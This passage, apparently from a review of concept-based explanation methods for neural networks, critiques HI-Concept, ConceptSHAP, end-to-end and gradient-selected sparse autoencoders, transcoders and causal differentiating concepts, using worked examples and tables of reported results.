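1. The scores are s₁ = 0.8 and s₂ = 0.6.
2. The rebuilt activation is (0.7, 0.6), so the auto-encoding loss is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005.
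3. The original prediction is σ(2.4) = 0.917 and the rebuilt one is σ(2.1) = 0.891. The prediction loss is 0.290, close to its minimum of 0.286.
4. Setting s₁ to zero gives the activation (0, 0.6) and a prediction of 0.5. The change is 0.391, so the causality loss is −0.391. Removing c₂ instead would have changed nothing.
5. The optimiser adjusts the concept vectors to lower the total. Turning c₁ towards h by 0.1 radians, for example, raises s₁ to 0.856 and the effect of removing it to 0.404. All three losses fall.

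The turn also increases the overlap between c₁ and c₂, which the regulariser penalises, but with ten concepts one pair makes up only 1/45 of that penalty. Although the turn moves c₁ slightly away from h₁, the only coordinate that ψ uses, the measured effect grows because the text now has a higher score and g still converts that score into the first coordinate.

### Experiments on images and text

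Zhao and colleagues report two measures of influence. Each is the absolute change in a quantity after removing a concept, averaged over the concepts. The first, which they call the Causal Concept Effect, measures the change in the predicted probabilities. Goyal and colleagues' measure of the same name keeps the sign of the change and applies to the classifier itself. The second, accuracy change, measures the change in the recovery rate, which is the share of the original model's predictions that the concept model reproduces.

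The first experiment used pictures containing up to 15 kinds of shape, but only the first five kinds determined the labels. To imitate confounding, Zhao and colleagues made each of the other shapes match a partner among those five with probability q, where q = 0.5 means no correlation. At q = 0.5, the average accuracy change was 6.1 percentage points for ConceptSHAP and 9.4 for HI-Concept. The changes were 3.5 and 6.8 points at q = 0.65, and 6.0 and 12.2 points at q = 0.75.

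Zhao and colleagues conclude that HI-Concept's advantage grows with confounding, but the gap was the same at the first two levels, and they used a single random seed. Because the five shapes that mattered were known, they could also have tested more directly whether the concepts matched those shapes. Yeh and colleagues had done this for ConceptSHAP on the uncorrelated version of the pictures. Its concept vectors identified the right shapes with 98% accuracy, compared with 88% for principal component analysis (PCA). Zhao and colleagues show a few example images but give no such score, so the experiment doesn't show whether HI-Concept avoided the shapes that were merely correlated.

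For text, Zhao and colleagues used IMDB film reviews and AG-News articles, which are sorted into four topics. They explained the predictions of a small transformer trained from scratch, fine-tuned versions of BERT and T5, and Llama-7B, which was given two worked examples before each text it classified. T5 and Llama-7B generate words, so they kept the probabilities of the label words and combined the rest into "Other". Every method used ten dimensions or concepts. In the table, the first figure is the recovery rate and the second is the average accuracy change in percentage points.

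| Data and model | ConceptSHAP | PCA | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, small transformer | 84.4%, 1.30 | 85.2%, 0.01 | 88.8%, 11.06 |
| IMDB, BERT | 95.8%, 0.06 | 96.7%, 0.02 | 93.0%, 8.99 |
| IMDB, T5 | 0.0%, 20.21 | 98.9%, 0.02 | 99.5%, 62.47 |
| IMDB, Llama-7B | 18.8%, 1.60 | 95.2%, 0.03 | 87.9%, 28.69 |
| AG-News, small transformer | 73.0%, 0.00 | 100.0%, 0.03 | 99.5%, 7.12 |
| AG-News, BERT | 93.5%, 4.44 | 99.8%, 0.01 | 99.9%, 10.54 |
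| AG-News, T5 | 0.0%, 0.01 | 97.4%, 0.01 | 99.5%, 72.37 |
| AG-News, Llama-7B | 17.0%, 2.83 | 85.4%, 0.03 | 81.5%, 27.79 |

HI-Concept had the largest accuracy change in all eight cases, even when two other baselines, k-means clustering and a variational autoencoder, were included. It also had the highest recovery rate of the five methods in four cases, but the lowest for BERT on film reviews, where Zhao and colleagues had given the causality loss three times its usual weight. The ConceptSHAP entry for T5 on IMDB looks like an error. The 2024 paper gives a recovery rate of 0% and an accuracy change of 20.21 points, which would mean that removing concepts made the concept model more accurate. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues had reported the same accuracy change with a recovery rate of 60.2%.

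HI-Concept took only moderately longer to train than ConceptSHAP. With BERT, it took 227 seconds rather than 199 on IMDB, and 2,242 rather than 1,750 on AG-News.

### The gain on Llama-7B

The 2024 paper's introduction highlights the result for Llama-7B on AG-News, where the accuracy change rose from 2.83 points with ConceptSHAP to 27.79 with HI-Concept. The comparison is weak because ConceptSHAP's concept model reproduced only 17% of Llama's predictions. Always guessing Llama's most common answer would have reproduced about 37%, which is what the k-means baseline scored, with the precision and recall of a constant guess. A concept model that is usually wrong has few correct predictions to lose, so its small accuracy change is weak evidence about the concepts.

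PCA is a stronger baseline for recovery. It reproduced 85.4% of the predictions, compared with 81.5% for HI-Concept, but removing one of its components had almost no effect, while HI-Concept's concepts had much larger effects. This difference may not support HI-Concept, because masking a PCA component may have left most of the activation intact. For T5 on AG-News, a single component recovered 97.4% of the predictions, as many as all ten, yet removing any one component, including that one, made almost no difference. The other nine would therefore have to be almost sufficient without it, which is surprising because PCA constructs its components to be uncorrelated.

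A better test of the causality loss is to train HI-Concept without it. Zhao and colleagues left out one loss at a time for BERT. They labeled the table of results IMDB but called the dataset AG-News in the text, and the figures for the full method match their AG-News results.

| Training | Recovery rate | Change in probability | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 99.90% | 0.058 | 10.54 |
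| Without causality loss | 99.92% | 0.029 | 2.95 |
| Without auto-encoding loss | 93.46% | 0.028 | 6.11 |
| Without regulariser | 95.76% | 0.041 | 6.23 |
| Without prediction loss | 68.00% | 0.035 | 17.41 |

The causality loss doubled the change in probability and more than tripled the change in accuracy, while barely reducing recovery. This is much better evidence that the causality loss helps than the Llama-7B comparison, where HI-Concept also had the auto-encoding loss and a lower score threshold (0.1, against 0.3 for ConceptSHAP). Either of these differences could explain why one concept model worked and the other did not.

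HI-Concept can have a higher average effect without finding stronger individual concepts. For BERT on AG-News, its average was higher than ConceptSHAP's because fewer of its concepts had no effect. Its most influential concept changed the probabilities by 0.130, compared with 0.134 for ConceptSHAP's. HI-Concept's top concept was easier to interpret, with keywords such as "bush", "eu" and "china", while ConceptSHAP's mixed "NASA" and "Microsoft" with "red" and "game". If the reported figures were calculated after discarding concepts with almost no effect, that step would raise HI-Concept's average even without a causality loss.

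### Adding concepts one at a time

Zhao and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They started with every concept except the most important one set to zero, then restored the others in order of importance. If each concept contributes something, the recovery rate should rise gradually. They report that only HI-Concept showed this gradual rise for all the models.

For T5 on AG-News, the share of predictions that HI-Concept recovered instead stayed at zero with one to five concepts, then jumped to 50% with six and 99% with seven. T5 assigned the four topics about equally often, so removing a concept specific to one topic should lower the recovery rate by about 25 points. Removing one concept changed the rate by 72 points on average, so it usually made the concept model fail on most topics.

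This resembles the earlier min(a, b) example, in which removing either complaint has the full effect but adding one alone has none. The causality loss favours this kind of dependence. If a prediction depends on three concepts in equal shares, removing one has a third of the total effect. If it depends on the minimum of the three, removing any one has the whole effect. A large average effect can therefore come from a concept model that fails whenever one of its scores is missing, rather than from concepts that each account for part of the prediction.

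The number of concepts also mattered. For BERT on AG-News, Zhao and colleagues found the largest effects with five concepts, close to the number of topics, but recovery was better with ten. With 50 or 100, the concept model failed to learn. They recommend more concepts for tasks with more labels, but finding a rare or unexpected concept may take many more than the number of labels suggests.

Most of the experiments used the last layer before the output, where BERT represents the whole text by one vector. In the 2023 version, Zhao and colleagues reported average effects of about 0.150 at layers 3, 6 and 9 but only 0.058 at layer 12. At the earlier layers, each token has its own concept scores, which they say allows finer control. Concepts from those layers were harder to name. One from layer 9 combined "government", "internet", "bomb" and "baseball", and another consisted mostly of adjectives.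 Those from layer 12 mostly corresponded to single news topics. They therefore recommend the last layer for finding coherent concepts, though a concept from that layer may add little information beyond the label.

### The human study

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the explanations helped people predict BERT's decisions. Participants read 100 news articles and guessed which topic BERT had assigned to each, first unaided and then with explanations. The explanations from the two concept methods consisted of highlighted words and topic keywords, which GPT-3.5 had summarised into short labels. The study also tested Polyjuice, which estimates how much each word matters by rewriting the sentence in various ways.

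| Measure | No help | ConceptSHAP | Polyjuice | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of BERT's decision | 72.5% | 68.5% | 73.5% | 80.5% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Seconds per question | 10.7 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 9.3 |

Predicting a model's decisions is a sensible test of an explanation, and participants were most accurate and confident with HI-Concept. But there were only four participants, all PhD students working in areas related to AI. If each condition had 200 answers, which fits the percentages, they got 16 more right with HI-Concept than with no help. A bigger problem is that participants saw the same articles first without help, then with ConceptSHAP's explanations, and finally with HI-Concept's. They may have done better at the end partly because they had already read the articles and thought about them. Showing each person different articles in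 each condition, in random order, would have avoided this.

The result is also weak evidence of causal influence. HI-Concept's keywords at the last layer usually indicate a single topic, and a label such as "sports" can help someone guess BERT's answer even if BERT doesn't use the highlighted words.

In the 2023 study, Zhao and colleagues asked four people to choose up to three words they thought had most caused each prediction, then calculated how much importance each method gave to those words. The average was 0.83 for HI-Concept and 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. HI-Concept therefore agreed better with people's ideas about which words ought to matter, but the participants couldn't see which words BERT had used.

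### Effects inside the concept model

HI-Concept's main weakness is that both the training and the quantitative tests measure influence in the concept model instead of the original. The effect that HI-Concept maximises is

ψ(g(s with sᵢ = 0)) − ψ(g(s))

while the effect of removing the concept's direction from the original model is

ψ(h − cᵢ(cᵢ·h)) − ψ(h)

Both formulas use the same later layers ψ, but the first applies them to activations that g constructs. Because g is trained to estimate a whole activation from a few scores, it can fill in features that the concept vector doesn't measure.

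The earlier example of confounding shows how this can go wrong. Let h = (Z, E), where the prediction is σ(2Z) and E has no influence. Suppose for now that Z and E always agree. The score for the concept vector c = (0, 1) depends only on E. It is positive when E = 1 and zero when E = −1. The network g can learn to rebuild every activation perfectly by mapping a positive score to (1, 1) and a zero score to (−1, −1). Removing the concept when E = 1 changes the rebuilt activation from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), and the prediction falls from 0.881 to 0.119. But in the original model, removing the direction c from (1, 1) gives (1, 0), and the prediction stays at 0.881.

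A concept vector that reads Z would have exactly the same effect in the concept model as one that reads E, so the causality loss would be the same for both. If Z and E agree in only 90% of texts, the prediction loss is lower for Z, because a concept model based on E gets 10% of the predictions wrong. But ConceptSHAP already selected for better prediction. The causality loss was supposed to separate causes from correlates, and it does not help with that in this example.

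Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, describe the general problem. They point out that effects computed through a decoder such as g explain the rebuilt predictor, ψ(g(s)), which can differ from the original. They also prove a limit on how far the two predictions can differ:

prediction error ≤ L × rebuilding error

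Both errors are root-mean-square averages over the inputs, and L is the largest factor by which ψ can magnify a change in its input. A smaller rebuilding error lowers the limit, which is a reason to use the auto-encoding loss. In tests on an image classifier, the actual prediction error was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer. But the limit only applies to predictions made with all the concepts present. In the example where Z and E always agree, both errors are zero, but the estimated effect of removing the concept is still wrong.

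Another difficulty is that HI-Concept's decoder, g, is nonlinear, so different measures of a concept's effect can disagree. If both g and ψ are linear, apart from a constant, removing a concept, inserting it alone and multiplying its score by the gradient all give the same result, and the concepts' effects add up to the prediction. Kůr and colleagues tested a nonlinear decoder with 50 concepts. The sum of the removal effects differed from the rebuilt class score by 4.46 on average, compared with 2.40 for insertion and 0.09 for the gradient method. For four linear decoders, the differences were practically zero. The contrast between removing and inserting concepts in T5 may be an example of this problem.

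A flexible g can also make poor concepts look good. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) proposes checking that a measure rates explanations built from random concepts as less faithful than those built from discovered ones. Earlier measures based on complex surrogate models failed this check, so the paper uses a linear surrogate instead. Zhao and colleagues report no test with random concept vectors, so it isn't clear how much of HI-Concept's high recovery comes from the concepts and how much from g.

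Their loss ablation shows that a large effect in the concept model need not reflect the original model. Training without the prediction loss raised the accuracy change from 10.54 to 17.41 points, the highest figure in the table, while the recovery rate fell from 99.90% to 68.00%. BERT was the same in both cases, so the increase came entirely from a different and less accurate concept model. Zhao and colleagues rightly say that these results cannot be trusted because recovery was so low. But high recovery isn't enough to make the effects trustworthy, as the example with Z and E shows.

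Running the original model could settle the question. For each concept, one would subtract the part of the activation along cᵢ, run ψ on what remains, and compare the change in each text's prediction with the change in the concept model. The two changes should have the same sign and roughly the same size. Repeating the test with random directions, and with concept vectors trained without the causality loss, would show whether the causality loss had found directions with unusually large effects in the original model.

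A second test would add the concept model's own change to the original activation:

h ← h + g(s with sᵢ = 0) − g(s)

This keeps whatever g failed to rebuild, much as Marks and colleagues kept the error terms of their sparse autoencoders. But it tests the features that g changes, which may not be the ones that cᵢ reads. In the example with Z and E, it would turn (1, 1) into (−1, −1) and produce the full effect, although the concept reads only E. If a concept passed the second test and failed the first, it would be useful for controlling the model, but its score would not show what the model had used.

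Neither version of the paper reports these tests, but Zhao and colleagues caution that HI-Concept only encourages large effects, and that people should treat it as "an assistive tool" rather than as "ground-truth".

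## Sparse dictionaries trained on the model's output

HI-Concept uses the model's predictions to train about ten concepts. SAEs, which have thousands of latents, can also learn from the model's output. Most of these methods train the latents as a group to reproduce the output, without rewarding any individual latent for having a large effect.

### What reconstruction error misses

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, h₁ and h₂. h₁ is +10 or −10 and h₂ is +1 or −1, with both values equally likely in each case. The model's probability of "negative" is p = σ(2h₂), so p doesn't depend on h₁. An SAE that can keep only one direction has an average squared error of 1 if it keeps h₁ and 100 if it keeps h₂, so ordinary training keeps h₁. The SAE then explains 99% of the variance, but it rebuilds h₂ as 0, so every rebuilt activation gives p = 0.5.

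The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares outputs instead of activations:

KL = Σ_b p_b log(p_b / p̂_b)

Here p_b is the original probability of output b and p̂_b is the probability computed from the rebuilt activation. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. In the example, it is 0.328 if the SAE keeps h₁ and zero if it keeps h₂, so an SAE trained on the output keeps h₂ instead of h₁.

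A small KL divergence also limits how far the predictions can move. *FACE* (2025), which adds a KL term to matrix factorisation, uses the fact that the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most √(2KL). A divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a total change of at most 0.2. A small squared error does not guarantee a small change in the predictions on its own.

In real models, the size of an error poorly predicts its effect. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) made random changes to activations and measured the effect on next-token loss, the negative log-probability of the actual next token. The size of a change correlated only weakly with its effect, which varied by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on the change's direction.

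### End-to-end SAEs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the output as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and record the activation h at one layer and the final output.
2. Encode h as latents and rebuild it from them as ĥ.
3. Put ĥ in place of h and run the remaining layers, ψ.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the two outputs and add a sparsity penalty, λΣaᵢ.
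5. Work backwards through ψ to find the gradient of this total, and use it to update the SAE but not the model.

Nothing in this loss compares ĥ with h, so the SAE can drop whatever ψ ignores. But ĥ may then produce the right output by a different route, for example by using a computation in a later layer that the original activation never triggers. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues also tried a version with a downstream reconstruction term:

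KL + λ Σᵢ aᵢ + β Σₖ ‖h⁽ᵏ⁾ − ĥ⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

The last sum compares the two runs' activations at each layer after the SAE. Because the residual stream carries h forward, dropping variation that doesn't affect the output also creates errors at later layers, which this term penalizes. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage less important latents.

The table compares three SAEs trained at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that degraded the model's output by similar amounts. Each started with 46,080 latents. The last column gives the average length of the rebuilt activation relative to the original, excluding the first token of each text.

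| Training target | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in next-token loss | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 92% |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 31% |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 56% |

The ordinary SAE needed at least about twice as many active latents as the end-to-end SAEs. Giving it a larger dictionary or twice as much data made no noticeable difference. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

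Training on the output alone shrank the reconstructed activations to less than a third of their original length. GPT-2 rescales activations at the input to each block, so the later layers could still compute similar outputs. But the shrinkage complicates interventions, because subtracting aᵢdᵢ from the original activation may remove only part of the concept if the latent's value aᵢ is too small. The activations in later layers also differed much more from the originals than with the ordinary SAE. Adding the downstream term largely corrected this.

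Braun and colleagues also found a counterpart to h₁ in a real model. Before layer 10, the direction of greatest variance had extreme values at the first token. The SAE with the downstream term preserved this direction there but mostly lost it at other positions, where the correlation between original and rebuilt values was 0.26. Replacing the values at those other positions with ones from other texts changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.01, less than the same replacement did for any of the other 29 leading principal components. The ordinary SAE preserved the direction and had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from it, a region where the SAE with the downstream term had two.

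### Choosing latents by their gradients

Olmo and colleagues kept the ordinary reconstruction loss but changed which latents the SAE may use. In a TopK SAE, only the k latents with the highest values stay active. Their gradient SAE instead keeps the k latents with the highest scores:

scoreᵢ = aᵢ + βaᵢ|dᵢ·∇L|

L is the next-token loss as a function of the activation, so aᵢ|dᵢ·∇L| estimates how much removing latent i would change the loss. If β = 1, a latent with a value of 2 and a slope |dᵢ·∇L| of zero scores 2, while one with a value of 1 and a slope of 3 scores 4. The SAE keeps the second latent, which is less active but more influential, and must learn to rebuild the activation from latents like it. Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000. The slopes they measured averaged around 0.000025, so the second term is about 2.5 times the first.

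At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the gradient SAE damaged the model's output slightly less than a TopK SAE with the same number of active latents. The difference was larger for steering. On average, adding a latent's direction from the gradient SAE raised the probability of the tokens it pointed towards over five times as much as adding one from the TopK SAE, and it raised other tokens' probabilities less. The most influential latents were about equally strong in both SAEs, but fewer of the gradient SAE's latents had no effect.

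The steering result is better evidence than the improvement in the rebuilt output. The gradient depends on which token actually comes next, so the choice of active latents can pass on information about that token that isn't in h. This may explain some of the improvement, but not the steering effects, which depend only on the latents' directions. Olmo and colleagues also warn that the gradient may miss large effects if small changes to the original activation barely affect the output, the same problem that saturation causes for attribution.

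### A short fine-tune

Training on the output for only a short time gives much of the same benefit. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction error and then used this loss for the last 25 million tokens:

½(‖h − ĥ‖² + αKL)

The factor α rescales the KL term in each batch to match the squared error. This fine-tuning removed 20–50% of the increase in next-token loss caused by inserting the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, it took about half as long as training on both terms throughout. It did at least as well with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but worse with 20.

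Karvonen also limited fine-tuning to a rank-2 update of the SAE's weight matrices and still got more than half of the benefit. A rank-2 update can't change the directions of thousands of latents independently, so much of the improvement in the output probably comes from correcting a simple error that many latents share rather than from finding better concepts.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the SAE fixed and fine-tuned the language model around it, which removed 30–55% of the increase in loss. The latents now describe an altered model, so they are no longer a post-hoc explanation of the original.

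### Replacements that correct each other's errors

Matching the output is weaker evidence when several learned parts can compensate for one another. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. They replaced all four feed-forward blocks of a small language model with transcoders trained to minimize the KL divergence. Some learned from the original model's activations, and others from activations that already contained earlier transcoders' errors.

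Under the conditions used in training, the best transcoders increased the next-token loss by 0.18 and 0.32 respectively. Switching the conditions raised these increases to about 2.9 to 3.5 for transcoders trained on original activations and 1.6 to 2.2 for the others. If each transcoder had learned what its block computes, the switch should have made little difference. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for errors elsewhere. A single end-to-end SAE may be less prone to this problem because there are no other SAEs whose errors it could correct.

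*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a "bridging loss" to discourage such arrangements. At each layer, the method feeds activations from the model with sparse parts into the remaining layers of the target model, and vice versa. It then penalises the KL divergence between the resulting outputs and the target's own output, so the activations must work in both models.

### Interpretability and stability

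Training on the output alone makes the latents less reproducible. Braun and colleagues found that two SAEs trained this way with different random seeds learned quite different latents, whereas ordinary SAEs and those with the downstream term learned similar ones. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each transcoder latent with the most similar one from another run, and the average cosine similarity was 0.44 for transcoders trained on the output and 0.81 for those trained to reproduce activations. Evidently, many different dictionaries can produce nearly the same output.

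Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find a stable core of latents by repeatedly training an SAE and keeping those that contributed most to the next-token loss, estimated by gradient times activation. After seven cycles on Gemma-2-2B, they had 197 latents. But each cycle started with the previous core's encoder weights, so their repeated selection doesn't show that independent runs would find the same latents.

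The evidence on interpretability is mixed:

- Braun and colleagues used language models to describe latents and predict their activations from the descriptions. SAEs with the downstream term scored about the same as ordinary ones with similar numbers of active latents. When they compared SAEs that did similar damage to the output, the downstream version scored higher at two of three layers.
- Olmo and colleagues' three human raters found gradient and TopK latents similarly interpretable, and end-to-end latents slightly less so.
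- Bushnaq and colleagues found that texts activating the same latent had less in common for transcoders trained on the output than for those trained on activations.
- Karvonen's fully end-to-end SAEs did worse on several standard tests, including one that ablates latents to remove a spurious correlation from a classifier. The short fine-tune lowered scores on that test for SAEs with a ReLU and raised them for TopK SAEs.

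Karvonen suggests that end-to-end latents might be more faithful to the model but harder to interpret. That could explain their lower scores, but so could worse concepts. A closer match to the model's output doesn't show which explanation is right. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs with an average KL divergence 1–3% lower than that of ordinary SAEs, but they did not preserve behaviour uniformly across tasks or concentrate known concepts in a few latents.

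The random seed can also affect how well latents steer a model. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) studied 15 dictionaries for an astronomy model and found that the differences between seeds were larger than the effect under test, and that reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries would steer well.

### Preserving the output or maximising effects

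An output-preserving loss keeps the prediction from the reconstructed activation, ψ(ĥ), close to the prediction from the original, ψ(h). An impact loss, like the one in HI-Concept, rewards a large change in the prediction when a concept is removed. A dictionary can do well on either loss and badly on the other.

In the earlier model, p = σ(2h₂) with h₂ = 1, an SAE could rebuild h₂ from one latent contributing 1 or from ten latents with the same direction, each contributing 0.1. Both dictionaries reproduce the output exactly and have the same sparsity penalty, Σaᵢ, so a loss that rewards preserving the output doesn't distinguish between them. But removing the single latent lowers p from 0.881 to 0.5, while removing one of the ten lowers it only to 0.858.

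An impact loss is lower with the single latent, but it would be lower still with two opposing latents. If one contributes +6 to h₂ and the other −5, the sum is still 1 and the output is still right. Removing the +6 latent lowers p almost to zero, and removing the −5 latent raises it almost to one. Both effects are nearly as large as possible, although no activation in the original model has h₂ = 6 or h₂ = −5. This solution raises the sparsity penalty from λ to 11λ, so the outcome depends on the relative weights of the two losses.

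An experiment on GPT-2 gives some evidence that training a dictionary to preserve the model's output doesn't produce latents with large individual effects on that output. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added the directions of inactive latents to activations at layer 6 and measured the change in the output. Among SAEs with around 30 active latents per token, latents trained on the output alone had the smallest effects, and those trained with the downstream term as well had no larger effects than ordinary ones. However, this experiment tests steering, and a latent that has little effect when added to an unrelated text could still affect the output where it is normally active.

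Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, wanted latents with causal effects but rejected simply maximising the change from ablation, because it would weaken the incentive to keep concepts separate. They had trained small transformers on artificial languages and found an SAE latent that was active only on adjectives. Setting it to different values had essentially no effect on the generated text. They then added a loss that compares two tokens from the same text with similar latents, a and a′:

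‖G(ta + (1 − t)a′) − [tG(a) + (1 − t)G(a′)]‖²

G is the SAE's decoder followed by the rest of the model, and t is a random number between 0 and 1. Mixing the latents should therefore mix the outputs in the same proportions. After this training, changing the latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs changed the output as expected from the grammar, but large changes made the text much less grammatical. The loss favours concepts with a nearly linear effect on the output. Menon and colleagues found no such latents in languages that require counting or matching brackets, where the model relies more on attention.

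The main method of Bushnaq and colleagues decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations. It also trains the parts so that removing any combination of those a text doesn't need leaves the output nearly unchanged, and it enforces this by searching for the most damaging combinations. This discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow parts, because restoring the supposedly unneeded parts would distort the output. When they increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. But the protection was limited, as the KL divergence rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination to 25 after 160.

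## Concepts that must change for the behaviour to change

Another way to use the model's output is to compare texts on which the model behaves differently and look for the smallest difference in concepts that could explain the change. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, developed this approach. (The first author is Navita Goyal, who was not involved in the earlier paper on the Causal Concept Effect.)

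In the main example, a language model reads a short biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Suppose "yes" is likely for lawyers and doctors and unlikely for painters and teachers, whatever their gender. For accountants and lecturers, "yes" is more likely if the person is a man. Sorting the biographies by the probability of "yes" then gives four groups: high earners, medium-income men, medium-income women and low earners. Two concepts, gender and occupation, explain which group a biography belongs to.

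### Necessary and sufficient changes

Let G be 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and let O be 1, 0 or −1 for a high-, medium- or low-income occupation. A simplified model M assigns each pair z = (G, O) to one of the four groups. A concept is the causal differentiating concept between groups k and l if it meets two conditions:

- **Necessary:** copying the value of any other single concept from a text in l to a text in k never moves the second text into l.
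- **Sufficient:** for at least some pairs of texts, copying this concept's value alone does move the text into l.

Gender is the differentiating concept between medium-income men and medium-income women. Giving a male accountant the gender of a female lecturer moves him to the other group, but giving him her occupation does not, because both occupations are medium-income. Occupation is the differentiating concept between high earners and medium-income men. Changing a male lawyer into an accountant moves him to the medium-income men, but the same change puts a female lawyer among the medium-income women, so the second condition only has to hold for some pairs.

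### Why the search needs assumptions

Without further assumptions, an unsupervised search for concepts has no unique answer. Suppose two hidden concepts z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent with the same distribution. A process that generates texts from the second pair can first convert it back to the first, so both pairs fit the texts equally well.

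In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that such mixtures exist for any two or more independent concepts with a probability density. They also trained over 12,000 models on images, and the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick the good models without knowing the true concepts.

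Concepts are identifiable if every solution that fits the data equally well contains the same ones, apart from differences in order and scale. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, had proved that sufficiently diverse data can make concepts identifiable. Goyal and colleagues use the behaviour groups instead, with two assumptions:

1. The probability of each group is log-linear in the concepts: p(c | z) is proportional to exp(w_c·z), where w_c is a list of weights for group c.
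2. Every concept is the causal differentiating concept for some pair of groups.

The income example can satisfy both with weights of (0, 10) for high earners, (0, −10) for low earners, (5, 0) for medium-income men and (−5, 0) for medium-income women. A male lawyer then has a 99.3% probability of being a high earner, and a male accountant has a 98.7% probability of being a medium-income man.

### Training with a one-coordinate shift

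The training works as follows:

1. A small network τ, the bottleneck, compresses the language model's final-layer activation h into a few numbers, ẑ = τ(h). In the income example there are two.
2. A log-linear classifier predicts each text's group from ẑ. The prediction loss is the negative log-probability of the correct group, which encourages τ to keep information about behaviour and discard the rest.
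3. For groups k and l, the method guesses a shift δ̂ with only one nonzero coordinate. It then looks for a text from each group whose concept values differ by that shift. The contrastive loss is

   L_con = min ‖ẑ_l − ẑ_k − δ̂‖²

   where the minimum is over pairs of texts. In practice, Goyal and colleagues draw five texts from the other group and use the closest match.
4. The guessed shifts must together cover all the coordinates, so that none goes unused.

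A male accountant and a female lecturer have z = (1, 0) and (−1, 0) respectively, which differ only in the first coordinate. If τ had learned the sum and difference of G and O instead, the two people would be at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). These points differ in both coordinates, so the contrastive loss would penalise this solution.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem states that, under assumption 1, minimising the prediction loss recovers the true concepts up to an affine transformation, meaning a linear mixture plus a constant. Let q_c be the classifier's weights for group c. If its probabilities match the true ones, dividing the probability of group c by that of group 1 and taking logarithms gives

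(q_c − q₁)·ẑ = (w_c − w₁)·z

With d concepts, at least d + 1 suitably different groups give enough equations to solve for ẑ as a linear function of z. By the second theorem, adding assumption 2 and the contrastive loss removes this linear mixing, leaving only the order and scale of the concepts undetermined.

The first theorem assumes that the true group probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. If researchers form groups by clustering the probability of "yes", each biography always belongs to the same group, so its true group probabilities are each 0 or 1. A log-linear classifier can approach these values using many different versions of ẑ, and the equation above no longer determines which one is right.

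The second theorem also needs more than its stated assumptions. For example, the learned coordinates could be (G − O, O), the first of which mixes gender and occupation. A medium-income man and woman are then at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a male lawyer and a female painter are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each pair differs in only one coordinate, so the contrastive loss for both pairs of groups is zero despite the mixing. Comparing high earners with medium-income men as well would rule this solution out, but assumption 2 guarantees only one suitable pair of groups for each concept.

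The proof also requires real texts that differ in only one concept. If every lawyer in the data were a man and every painter a woman, occupation would still be the differentiating concept according to M, but no high earner and low earner would differ only in occupation.

### Recovering known concepts

Goyal and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each true concept with a learned coordinate and averages the absolute values of their correlations. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, except that the concepts' order and scale may differ. They compared the method with two baselines. One learned only to rebuild the input, and the other also learned to predict the behaviour group.

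| Data | Rebuilding only | Rebuilding and prediction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts, linear mixing | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Two concepts, nonlinear sparse mixing | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Two concepts, nonlinear dense mixing | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Three concepts, linear mixing | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Three concepts, nonlinear sparse mixing | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Three concepts, nonlinear dense mixing | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
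| Biographies, DistilBERT | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Biographies, Qwen-7B | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Biographies, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

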